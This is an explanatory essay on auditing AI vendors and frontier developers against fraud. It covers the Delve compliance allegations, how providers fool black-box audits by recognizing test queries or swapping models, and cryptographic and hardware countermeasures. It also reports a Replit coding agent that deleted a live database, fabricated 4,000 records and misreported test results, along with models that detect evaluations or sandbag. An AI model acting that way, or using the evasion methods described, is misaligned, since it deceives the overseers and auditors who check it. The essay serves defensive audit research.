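### The revised fraud standards

In 2025, the IAASB strengthened its rules on fraud for auditors of financial statements by publishing a revised ISA 240, which applies to audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. Under the revision, auditors are to consider fraud throughout their risk assessment instead of treating it as a separate exercise. The revision also clarifies what they must do when they suspect fraud. In reports on publicly traded companies, auditors will have to say more about the fraud-related matters that took most of their attention. The AICPA has been working on an update of its equivalent standard, AU-C 240.

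AI auditors aren't bound by ISA 240, the fraud standard for audits of financial statements. ISAE 3000 requires professional skepticism and has the auditor ask the company whether it knows of any actual, suspected or alleged intentional misstatement, but it lacks ISA 240's detailed procedures. The AICPA's AT-C 315, which covers examinations of a company's compliance with a law, is stricter than ISAE 3000 because it requires accountants to design their work to detect intentional as well as unintentional violations. An accountant who used it to examine a vendor's compliance with New York's hiring law would therefore have to consider how the vendor might cheat, while an auditor from outside the accounting profession could skip that step without breaking any rule.

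### Parmalat and Wirecard

Two large accounting frauds passed audits even though the auditors held what looked like evidence from outside the company.

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, collapsed in December 2003. Its Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat, supposedly had €3.95 billion at Bank of America, and Bonlat's auditor, the Italian arm of Grant Thornton, held a letter on the bank's letterhead confirming the balance. The bank then announced that the account did not exist and the letter was forged. Asking a bank to confirm a balance is a good procedure, but the auditor had reportedly sent its request through Parmalat's own mail, which allowed people at the company to intercept it and write the reply themselves.

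Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for insolvency in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. A trustee supposedly held the money in Asian bank accounts. The Financial Times reported that for several years Wirecard's auditor, EY, had relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard instead of asking the bank in Singapore directly. After the money had supposedly moved to the Philippines, the two banks named as holding it there said the documents were false and Wirecard was not a client. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

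The two failures need different remedies. Sending the request directly to Bank of America would probably have exposed Parmalat. With Wirecard, a direct letter to the trustee could have produced another false answer, because the trustee was outside the company but still had an interest in the outcome, so the auditor needed to contact the bank itself. Similarly, an AI auditor checking which model version was running should be wary of a cloud host's usage statement that the vendor downloaded and forwarded, and of a letter from a reseller that earns commission on the vendor's product.

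### The allegations against Delve

A more recent case involves Delve, a startup founded in 2023 that sells software to help companies prepare for SOC 2 audits. It was soon worth $300 million, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. On March 18, 2026, an anonymous former client accused Delve of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. Technology companies began to distance themselves from Delve, as Sherry reported for Inc., and the startup accelerator Y Combinator dropped it.

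*Delve*, by the accuser DeepDelver (2026), describes software full of finished records. A client could adopt minutes of board meetings that had not taken place, three security incidents for a simulation exercise, and a risk assessment listing the same ten risks that other clients received. The system allegedly showed completed training, secured laptops and background checks for employees who had done nothing. In negotiation, Delve's price dropped from $15,000 to $6,000, including a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test that DeepDelver says never took place. If the reported price is roughly accurate, it could hardly have paid for genuine testing, much like the fees of Gujarat's pollution auditors.

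DeepDelver also analyzed a leaked set of draft reports on Delve's clients, which included 494 SOC 2 reports. One stock sentence about endpoint security appeared in 493 of them, or 99.8 percent. That figure doesn't measure how much text the reports share, though people have taken it to mean that they were almost identical. The repeated sentence is weak evidence of fraud by itself, because companies that use the same list of controls will naturally describe them in similar words.

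Other findings are harder to explain. Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion and test results before the client had supplied a description of its system. One draft had one audit firm's cover and another firm's license number. According to all 259 Type 2 reports, the auditor could not test the same four controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. Supposedly, no client had had a security incident, changed key staff or lost a customer during the period. The result given for the cybersecurity insurance control was about cyber incidents, not whether the client had insurance.

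If each company had a 95 percent chance of losing no customers during the roughly three months its report covered, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about two in a million. Even at 99 percent per company, it would be only 7 percent. The results most likely came from a template, not from 259 separate tests. Someone who read a single report would have seen nothing odd, since many small companies go three months without losing a customer. The pattern appeared only when DeepDelver compared hundreds of reports, which is difficult because the AICPA restricts who may read a SOC 2 report.

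Delve denies the accusation. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that Delve provides software and draft reports, while independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It describes the minutes and policies as templates that clients must review and change, and says that overlap between reports is expected when clients use a standard set of controls. About two weeks later, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, apologized to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen "short of the standard we hold ourselves to." He offered free re-audits, removed some audit firms from Delve's network and halted all automation that touched audit work. He also wrote that an attacker had bought the product under false pretenses, stolen internal data and mixed fabricated claims with selective screenshots.

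Delve acknowledges that it supplied templates for board minutes and draft reports, and DeepDelver reproduces an email in which Kaushik concedes to customers that a public document had linked to draft audit reports. Records can also be genuine even if they were stolen. Delve and DeepDelver still disagree about whether clients replaced the template text with facts and whether auditors tested anything before they signed. DeepDelver's own experience as a client is direct evidence, but it comes from an anonymous person with a grievance who admits to having adopted inaccurate policies. DeepDelver also compared some draft reports with the final versions and found no difference except the signature. This suggests the auditors may not have tested anything, but confirming it would require their working papers, which DeepDelver did not have.

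The dispute has also reached the courts. Hackers stole data from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, after compromising LiteLLM, software that Mercor used. LiteLLM's maker had obtained its security certifications through Delve. *Mercor hit with 5 contractor lawsuits in a week over data breach* (Newsham and Rollet, 2026) reports that one of the contractors' suits seeks to hold Delve liable too. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the amended complaint, filed in a Texas federal court on April 5, 2026, alleges at least 494 fabricated compliance reports. The allegations were unproven that April, and no court had found any defendant liable.

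The plaintiffs also have a problem proving causation. Mercor was not a Delve customer, and the hackers got in by stealing the credentials that LiteLLM's maker used to publish its software. Even if the certifications were worthless, a genuine audit might not have prevented the theft. The plaintiffs treat the maker's decision to leave Delve and recertify elsewhere as an implicit admission, but a company might do that just to reassure its customers.

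Carl Mayes of the AICPA told the Journal of Accountancy that some accounting firms are "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms" without using the professional judgment that the standards require. The auditee pays for the platform that organizes its evidence, so the platform's vendor has an interest in the auditee passing. If the platform also drafts the auditor's tests and results, the auditor does little more than sign the report.

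### How generative AI changes the cost

The scheme that DeepDelver describes would have needed very little AI, and DeepDelver complains that the product had almost none. A simple template can produce a thousand sets of minutes for practically nothing, but outsiders can spot them because they are all alike. For a few cents, a language model can write different minutes for each company, including its products, its managers' names and a plausible disagreement about a release. If the results had been worded differently in each of the 259 reports, the comparison would have shown much less.

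Generative AI also makes it easier to keep a set of false records consistent. Ten documents form 45 pairs, and a contradiction in any pair could alert the auditor. A forger once had to reread everything after each change, but a model can now revise the risk assessment, the minutes and the test report together. Programmers could already fake logs easily, though invented numbers tend to be too regular, like the pollution readings in Gujarat. An employee with no training in statistics can now ask a model for a program that generates realistically varied records for 2,000 invented applicants. Fewer people then need to take part in the deception, so fewer might report it.

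Evidence that people actually use AI to fake records comes mostly from simpler documents. AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims, said that AI-generated receipts made up about 14 percent of the fraudulent documents it detected in September 2025, up from none a year earlier. AppZen profits from alarm about fake receipts, and its figure excludes any fakes it missed. A restaurant receipt is also much easier to invent than a year of release approvals. Still, the figure shows that ordinary employees adopted the technique within months of image generators becoming good enough.

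AI systems can also produce false records that nobody asked for. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database, created records for 4,000 people who did not exist and misreported the results of software tests. If a hiring software vendor has an agent run its bias tests and write the report, the managers who sign the representation letter may believe a false result. Interviewing them would not help the auditor, because they would not know the result was false.

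Automated checking does not necessarily catch false records. Delve, describing its process, wrote that its AI examined every upload before auditors saw it, matching screenshots to controls and scanning policies for the required language. Such a check helps an honest company find missing documents and incomplete wording, but it also shows a dishonest company what an auditor might question, so the company can fix the document before submitting it. Auditors can also use models to look for contradictions, but a model that compares the vendor's documents only with one another will not detect a consistent set of forgeries.

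AI has made it much easier to fabricate records, but it has done much less to help people change records that other organizations hold. An employee can generate a convincing applicant log in an afternoon, but to make a customer's count of applicants match it, the employee would still have to break into the customer's recruitment system or persuade the customer to lie.

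## Checking records against sources the auditee does not control

Auditors can compare the hiring vendor's file with records that other organizations hold, such as the applicant lists in customers' recruitment systems. They can also test the software themselves, or ask the vendor for technical proof that nobody has changed the data or swapped the model. Some of these checks require more trust in the vendor than others.

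### Watching the export

Instead of accepting a finished file, the auditor can watch an engineer export the data from the live database. This check is the easiest to arrange and takes an hour or two of the engineer's time, but it also relies most on the vendor. The auditor writes the query, or at least reads it for filters that would leave applicants out, and copies the result before anyone can edit it. If someone had deleted the records of 100 rejected women from the file but not from the database, the new export would have 2,000 rows instead of 1,900.

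Watching an engineer export records does not reveal changes to the database itself, and the auditor may not know whether the engineer has connected to the live database or an altered copy. Giving little notice helps, because a convincing copy takes time to prepare.

### Outside information that the vendor passes on

Some of the vendor's evidence originally came from customers or a cloud host. Financial auditors must follow the PCAOB's rule on such information, paragraph .10A of AS 1105, for any fiscal year that starts on December 15, 2025 or later. The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) describes a company that receives a daily feed of customer payments from its bank and converts it for its accounting system. Because the company has processed the feed, the auditor checks a selection of the payments against the monthly bank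 statements, or tests the company's controls over the feed, before comparing recorded sales with the payments.

A hiring software vendor might similarly import applications from its customers' recruitment systems. The auditor could compare a selection of the imported rows with reports from the customers' systems. This would catch applications the vendor dropped or altered after the import, provided the reports are genuine. In the PCAOB's example, the bank statements also reach the auditor through the company, but the auditor has already checked their reliability and found no particular risk of fraud. An AI auditor who suspects the vendor should get the reports directly from the customers.

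The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets auditors skip separate testing of such information if there is no more than a remote possibility that someone changed it enough to make it unreliable. The staff's example is a large number of small invoices from unrelated suppliers, which the company stores exactly as it received them. In an AI audit, a customer's applicant count is much riskier, because changing that one number could turn a poor impact ratio into a good one.

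### Asking customers directly

A confirmation avoids this problem because the reply does not pass through the vendor. The current version of *AS 2310*, the PCAOB's standard on confirmations, applies to fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. According to IAS Plus' *PCAOB AS 2310*, the auditor must select the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. Parmalat's auditor reportedly failed at the second of these steps by sending its request through the company's mail. According to the SEC, the PCAOB revised the standard partly because more confirmations now travel electronically and through intermediaries, and because it had taken enforcement action against auditors who lost control of the process.

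For the hiring software, the auditor could ask each customer how many men and women applied and how many of each the software advanced. The total number of applicants alone would reveal deleted applicants but not altered outcomes. Suppose the vendor has 20 customers, each with 50 male and 50 female applicants, and the employee deleted five rejected women from each customer's data. The auditor could detect the deletions from any one customer's total, because the customer would report 100 applicants and the file would contain 95.

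The employee could instead take all 100 women from just three customers. An auditor who contacted five customers at random would then miss all three about 40 percent of the time. But the file would list only about 17 women at each of those three customers, 11 of whom advanced. An auditor who calculated selection rates by customer would notice the rate of roughly 65 percent at these three, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. Confirmations and analytical procedures therefore work better together than alone.

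The main difficulty is getting customers to answer. A vendor could help by requiring customers, in their contracts, to reply to auditors. The auditor can also use records kept for other purposes, such as bank statements. If the vendor charges $2 per applicant and its bank statement shows $4,000 in customer payments, the file should list 2,000 applicants. A file of 1,900 would account for only $3,800.

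None of this helps if a customer colludes with the vendor. Employers may have a reason to collude, since New York's law requires them to publish the result.

### People who know what happened

Someone who saw a colleague delete the records can tell the auditor about it even if no document shows the deletion. Auditors are more likely to hear such accounts if they choose whom to interview, speak to people separately, and include former employees and the recruiters who use the product. They can also set up a channel for reporting problems that is not run by the vendor. The accusations against Delve, for example, came from a former client, not from the auditors whose names were on the reports.

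Interviews and tip lines are inexpensive, but their results are unpredictable. A whistleblower may hold a grudge, know only part of the story or fear breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a person who acted alone may have left no witnesses. A tip is therefore most useful for choosing which records to examine. The absence of tips is very weak evidence that the records are sound.

### Running the software on the auditor's own data

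Even accurate records show only what the software did with past applicants. To find out how it treats other applications, the auditor has to run it on them. The auditor might write 500 pairs of applications that differ only in whether the first name is a man's or a woman's. Suppose the software advances only the man in 40 pairs and only the woman in 10. If names made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such tests.

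This test detects software that reacts to names, even if every record the vendor supplied is false. But it misses indirect effects. Software that deducts points for career breaks, which more women than men have taken, would deduct the same number from both applications in a pair. The test would then show no difference, even though the impact ratio among real applicants was 0.73. Writing realistic applications also takes time and knowledge of the jobs.

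The quarterly tests for AIUC-1 are another form of direct testing. A vendor that knows when a test is coming can prepare, so auditors may prefer to test covertly through a customer's account. The results are then more likely to reflect normal operation, as with the unannounced back-checks in Gujarat. The auditor needs the customer's consent and has to keep invented applicants out of real hiring decisions. The vendor's terms of service may also forbid such tests.

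Covert tests can reveal whether a company is using the model it claims. A company that sells access to a language model can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single response reveals this, and that honest companies also run the same model with different settings. Its test scores each response by how unlikely the claimed model would be to write it. A change of settings tends to shift the scores of a whole batch, while a substitute model produces individual responses that remain unusual.

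*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest company could still defeat a badly disguised test by recognizing the specially constructed questions and sending only those to the advertised model. *API-TAIL*'s method also requires access to the advertised model for comparison, which an outside auditor of proprietary hiring software would rarely have.

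### When the company recognizes the auditor's questions

Auditors often cannot test covertly. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues write in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) that regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit, which lets a platform give the auditor different answers than it gives its users.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report on how Meta responded when Japanese regulators searched its public ad library for scam advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on advertisers.

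A company may need to change very few answers. Suppose an auditor submits applications from 200 men and 200 women, and the software advances 60 men and 44 women, a ratio of 0.73. If the vendor changes four women's rejections to acceptances, the ratio rises to 0.8. Godinot and colleagues prove a general minimum:

changes needed ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

Here the true gap in selection rates is 0.08 and the permitted gap is 0.06, so the vendor needs 0.02 × 200 = 4 changes.

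A company can alter its system's answers during an audit without making them look suspicious. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who can use only one interface, provided by the company for the audit, cannot detect any manipulation that brings the result within the fairness limit. The auditor therefore needs something else to compare the answers with.

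An auditor can compare a platform's answers with a set of examples for which it knows the right answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated this with photographs of celebrities and US census data on employment. The simulated platforms adjusted their answers to look fair, and the auditor counted how many differed from the known ones. The platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups.

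Larger samples solved the problem in only one of the four setups shown, where the model judged whether a celebrity was smiling. Unmanipulated models rarely get this wrong, so manipulated answers stood out, and the gap a platform could hide shrank toward zero as the auditor's sample grew. In the other three setups, a platform could still hide some of the gap even when the sample was large. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that the auditor must keep the known answers private, because a platform that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

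Hiring is probably closer to the hard cases. Employers never find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so an auditor has few right answers to check against.

Godinot and colleagues try to keep the company from knowing which answers the auditor reads. The company first answers an agreed set of questions and commits to its answers. The auditor then reads a random subset using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides which entries someone reads from the database's owner. The auditor also includes some check questions whose true answers are known from elsewhere, such as the company's public product, and so catches the company if it has altered any of those answers.

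The table gives the calculated chance of catching a company with 50 check questions.

| What the model predicts | Groups compared | Ordinary audit | Hidden questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default | Gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech | Language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The doubling in the lower two rows comes largely from the simulation's assumptions. In the ordinary audit, the simulated company hides half its gap. When it doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, it hides the whole gap to improve its chances, so it changes twice the share of answers. A company satisfied with a roughly even chance of passing could change the same share as before and would be no easier to catch. The method is still useful because it makes cheating riskier, but it works poorly when one group is small, as in the hate speech data.

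A simpler comparison is to submit the same 400 applications again through a customer's account. If the hiring software always gives the same answer to the same application, the auditor will find all four changes, as long as the vendor does not recognize the applications. If 1 percent of the software's answers vary anyway, the auditor should expect about four differences, so finding four would not be enough to show that the records were changed.

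An AI model may also react to a test without any help from the company. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra detected when it was being evaluated.

### Access to the model itself

An auditor who obtains the software's code and the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) can run the system on a separate computer. The vendor then cannot change individual answers, and the auditor can search the code for rules that treat certain accounts differently.

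This requires the auditor to have engineers who can operate the system, and the vendor to hand over its most valuable trade secrets. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) argues that companies will not use auditing methods that expose their models and training data. It also says that even with full access, auditors find it very hard to detect when a company uses one model for the audit and another for its customers.

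### Hashes and signed logs

Cryptography can connect a record or a test result to a particular file without revealing the file. The simplest tool is a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

Suppose the vendor sends the auditor a hash of its applicant log every evening. If an employee in May deletes the records of women rejected in January, the log will no longer match the January hashes. A manager who approves a release in April likewise cannot add the approval to March's log without causing a mismatch. Digital signatures add evidence of whose key was used to approve an entry. These measures cost almost nothing, but the vendor has to start them before the period under audit.

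An auditor can use a hash to check only whether a log has changed since the program calculated the hash. If someone had already deleted the rejected women's records, or the software never created them, the incomplete log will still match its hash.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a public agency using AI to assess grant applications publish signed hashes of the approved model, scoring rules and instructions in a public log, so that it cannot quietly change the rules later. An outside verifier would then compare these hashes with a signed statement from the hardware on which the model runs.

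### Trusted hardware

Such statements come from a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip signs a description of the software inside it, called an attestation, with a secret key that does not leave the chip. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for AI tests that works as follows:

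1. The auditor encrypts the test code and questions, the company encrypts its model, and both send them to the protected environment.
2. The hardware runs the test and signs the result together with hashes of the model, code and questions. The signed result goes into a public log.
3. When customers later use the model in a protected environment, they receive an attestation that their answer came from the model that took the test.

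Checking records against outside sources catches a company that tests one version of a model and sells another, or that edits the result. The auditor doesn't see the model, and the company has less opportunity to prepare because it doesn't see the questions.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the protected environment, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores, and $0.12 on a graphics chip, which the prototype could not use. The protected environment therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the ratio for the ordinary cores, not the protected environment. The researchers expect an overhead as low as 5 times with graphics chips that support this kind of protection.

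The prototype also required compressing the model, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 59 percent to 51 percent. If a company deploys the uncompressed model, the audit covers a slightly different model from the one customers use.

The auditor and customers still have to trust the hardware's supplier, which was Amazon in this test. Researchers have also shown that people with physical access to the machine can attack it, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. Availability is also a problem, since according to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers this protection through the interface customers use to run models. A hiring software vendor that rents its model from one of them therefore cannot give its auditor such an attestation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes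 that attestation on AI chips needs more research before regulators can depend on it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the vendor convince an auditor that a calculation on secret data produced a certain result, without revealing the data. The auditor relies on mathematics instead of a chip maker. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) finds such proofs suitable for audits on demand. It recommends checking samples for systems that handle many requests, and using trusted hardware where the parties are willing to rely on it.

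*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system in which a company publishes hashes of its training data and model weights and proves that training on those data produced those weights. The company can then prove the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the data contain a copyrighted work. Audits cost as little as $10 for a simple recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving how a model was trained remains much harder than proving how it produced a single output, because training takes many more steps and often involves randomness.

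*FairZK* (2025) saves time by calculating fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on individual cases. It took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters. But such a proof does not show how the model treated its actual users.

OATH, the system by Franzese and colleagues, checks the answers that users received. Applied to the hiring software, it would work like this:

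1. **Commitment.** The vendor commits cryptographically to a model and a test dataset, which means it cannot change either later without the auditor noticing. It then proves that the gap in selection rates on that dataset is below a public limit.
2. **Receipts.** Whenever a customer submits an application, the customer signs it and the vendor signs the decision. The customer sends the auditor a hash of the two together, which reveals nothing about the applicant.
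3. **Counting.** At the audit, the vendor commits to its full set of applications and decisions. It proves that the gap between men and women in this set is below the limit.
4. **Spot checks.** The auditor has the vendor prove two things about a random sample of men and women. The committed model must really give the recorded decision, and the record must match the hash that the customer sent.

If an employee deleted 100 rejected women, the vendor would have 1,900 records for the auditor's 2,000 hashes. If the employee changed outcomes instead, the spot checks would probably catch it. Franzese and colleagues prove that when cheating changes the measured gap by ε, and the auditor checks ν records from each group, the chance of catching it is at least:

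1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

If the vendor makes a true gap of 0.08 look like 0.06, a change of 0.02, the auditor needs to check the records of 459 men and 459 women to have at least a 99 percent chance of catching the vendor, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01.

Franzese and colleagues timed the method on a laptop with logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The initial proof took between 10 and 157 seconds, depending on the dataset, and the receipts took about a quarter of a second per request. An audit with 7,600 spot checks took about 83 minutes. At that rate, the 918 checks for the hiring software would take about ten minutes. For a neural network with 42.5 million parameters, they estimate an average of 9.7 seconds of audit time per answered request.

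For these guarantees to hold, Franzese and colleagues assume that nobody invents customers, that customers submit true information, and that the vendor, customers and auditor do not collude. They consider the last assumption reasonable because collusion between companies and regulators carries severe penalties. That assumption is less convincing for hiring software, because the customer is an employer who may want a good impact ratio as much as the vendor does. Having applicants' own devices send the hashes would reduce this risk, although a vendor could still invent applicants.

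### Valid proofs of misleading results

A mathematically sound proof can still give the auditor little information about how a model will behave. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company that knows the audit data in advance can prepare a model to do well on those data alone. One such model scored over 99 percent on the audit data but less than 30 percent on fresh data of the same kind. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reliably reveal the problem.

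Luck and colleagues examined nine published proof systems and judged six at least partly vulnerable, often because they rely on public test data. OATH is among the three they consider resistant, though Franzese-McLaughlin worked on both papers. Luck and colleagues propose testing the model on fresh data independent of the model and its training. The company should commit to its model before it sees the test data, and the auditor should not reuse data the company has already seen. This makes audits more expensive because someone has to keep collecting new data.

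Fresh test data do not help when the audit concerns past decisions and the vendor supplies the records. A vendor that committed to the altered file of 1,900 applicants could still give a valid zero-knowledge proof that the impact ratio is 0.81. The deletion would also be harder to notice, because the auditor would never see the file. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a similar problem when several auditors pool their results. Proofs can show that the auditors calculated correctly, but not that the numbers they entered were the model's real answers.

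The proof also applies only to the committed model. Unless something ties the answers customers receive to that model, as OATH's receipts and spot checks do, the vendor can prove that version 12 is fair and sell version 14. An auditor can look for such a switch by sending test applications through a customer's account, but still needs a count from the customers to find the 100 missing women.

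## Auditing the developer of a frontier AI model

Brundage and colleagues call companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI frontier AI developers, meaning that their general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best available. Each company runs many models at once, some only for its own staff, whereas an auditor can describe the hiring vendor's product in a sentence. The outcomes an auditor would worry about most, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, have no agreed measure like the impact ratio.

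### What changes

The company usually writes the criteria itself. Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and lists the protections the company will add when a model crosses one. The company can revise this framework. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Such changes may be improvements, because early thresholds were partly guesswork. But an auditor who uses only the current version will not notice if the company would have failed the old one.

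Much of the risk also arises inside the company. On July 15, 2026, the date to which Anthropic's report applies, only Anthropic's staff could use its most capable model. Developers let such models write code and run experiments on company systems, so a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could do damage before any customer sees it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that outside assurance mostly did not cover internal use before release. Evaluators have since begun to examine such use. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from the nonprofit METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally.

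Finally, the most informative records are often secret. Details of how a company trains its models would help competitors, and details of its safeguards would help attackers.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens:

- The auditor examines the main product, while a version made for one customer runs with weaker safeguards.
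- The auditor tests a model, and the company then gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. The model is the same, but the system behaves differently.
- Each part is safe alone but the combination is not. A model may refuse a harmful request in one chat but help with pieces of it in several others.
- The public interface is secure, but the servers that store the model's weights are not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

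They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models.

### Four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale of how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Access | Reliance on the company's word | Scope | Cost and feasibility |
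|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Interface access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Heavy; the auditor takes most statements at face value | One system, for a few weeks or months | $300,000 to $600,000; feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to model internals; samples of logs; safety documents, computing records and past incidents; interviews across departments | Moderate; the auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes that samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months | $1 million or more; feasible by mid-2026 with investment |
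| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal communications | Low; the auditor verifies every important claim but trusts the monitoring equipment | The whole company, for several years | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 with major investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs throughout the infrastructure; unannounced inspections; tests of hardware samples | Minimal; the auditor assumes the company may try to cheat | The whole company, continuously | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 with major investment |

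Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of practice at the time and admit that it would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields. At this level, an auditor might report finding no evidence in three weeks of testing that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is a negative conclusion, like the one an accountant gives in a limited assurance report. The auditor could miss a capability that takes more skill to bring out, or a model the company had not mentioned.

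At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the tested model is the one in use. The auditor also looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. An audit at this level can expose careless work and cherry-picked results, but is unlikely to uncover a long-running effort to hide something in records outside the sample.

An AAL-3 auditor may examine any system or decision and follows major training runs as they happen. Someone other than the auditee must pay for the audit. The audit should uncover most concealment, but a company could still escape detection by compromising the monitoring equipment or colluding with several other parties.

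Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out deception serious enough to change the auditor's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues borrow its standard from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can, and suggest that the United States and China might need such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety. Several independently chosen teams would inspect the company, and whistleblowers could earn bounties for revealing hidden computing power. These teams could still miss an entirely new method of evasion.

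The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These recommendations are realistic, but neither level is designed to catch a company determined to deceive its auditor.

### What the top two levels still need

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They called on governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research, and on the leading companies to take part in early trials.

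Auditors lack reliable compute accounting, a way to track what a company does with its computing power. Suppose a developer has 10,000 AI chips, which can supply 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the company's records of training, research and customer use add up to 6.5 million, the auditor needs an explanation for the other 700,000. The chips may have been idle, or the company may have trained a model it did not disclose. If a dangerous model would take 500,000 chip-hours to train, the auditor cannot rule out that the company trained one.

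The calculation also assumes the auditor knows about every chip, including any the company rents elsewhere. AAL-4 therefore adds physical inspections, and the top two levels rely on cryptographic records of how the company trained each model. Attested hardware and mathematical proofs could supply some of this evidence, but they do not yet work efficiently at the scale of a frontier model.

Auditors also need a way to examine secret material without being able to leak it. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tested software for this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The software ran evaluations inside hardware that shielded both the model and the tests, but the trials used only small models that were not in commercial use.

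Better monitoring software would help auditors notice when a model's behavior drifts or a company starts an undisclosed training run. Researchers also have to work out how to combine findings about models, hardware and management into one conclusion about a company. Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument engineers use to show that a system such as an aircraft is safe enough.

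### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own models. Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Brundage and colleagues, three of whom worked at METR, count that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

A year later, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one section of the August 2026 report. In it, Anthropic makes eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all settings is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several of the remaining kinds of misalignment.

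The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight." It was purely a document review, with less access than AAL-1 normally involves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but made no redactions. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so their main reason will weaken as the models improve.

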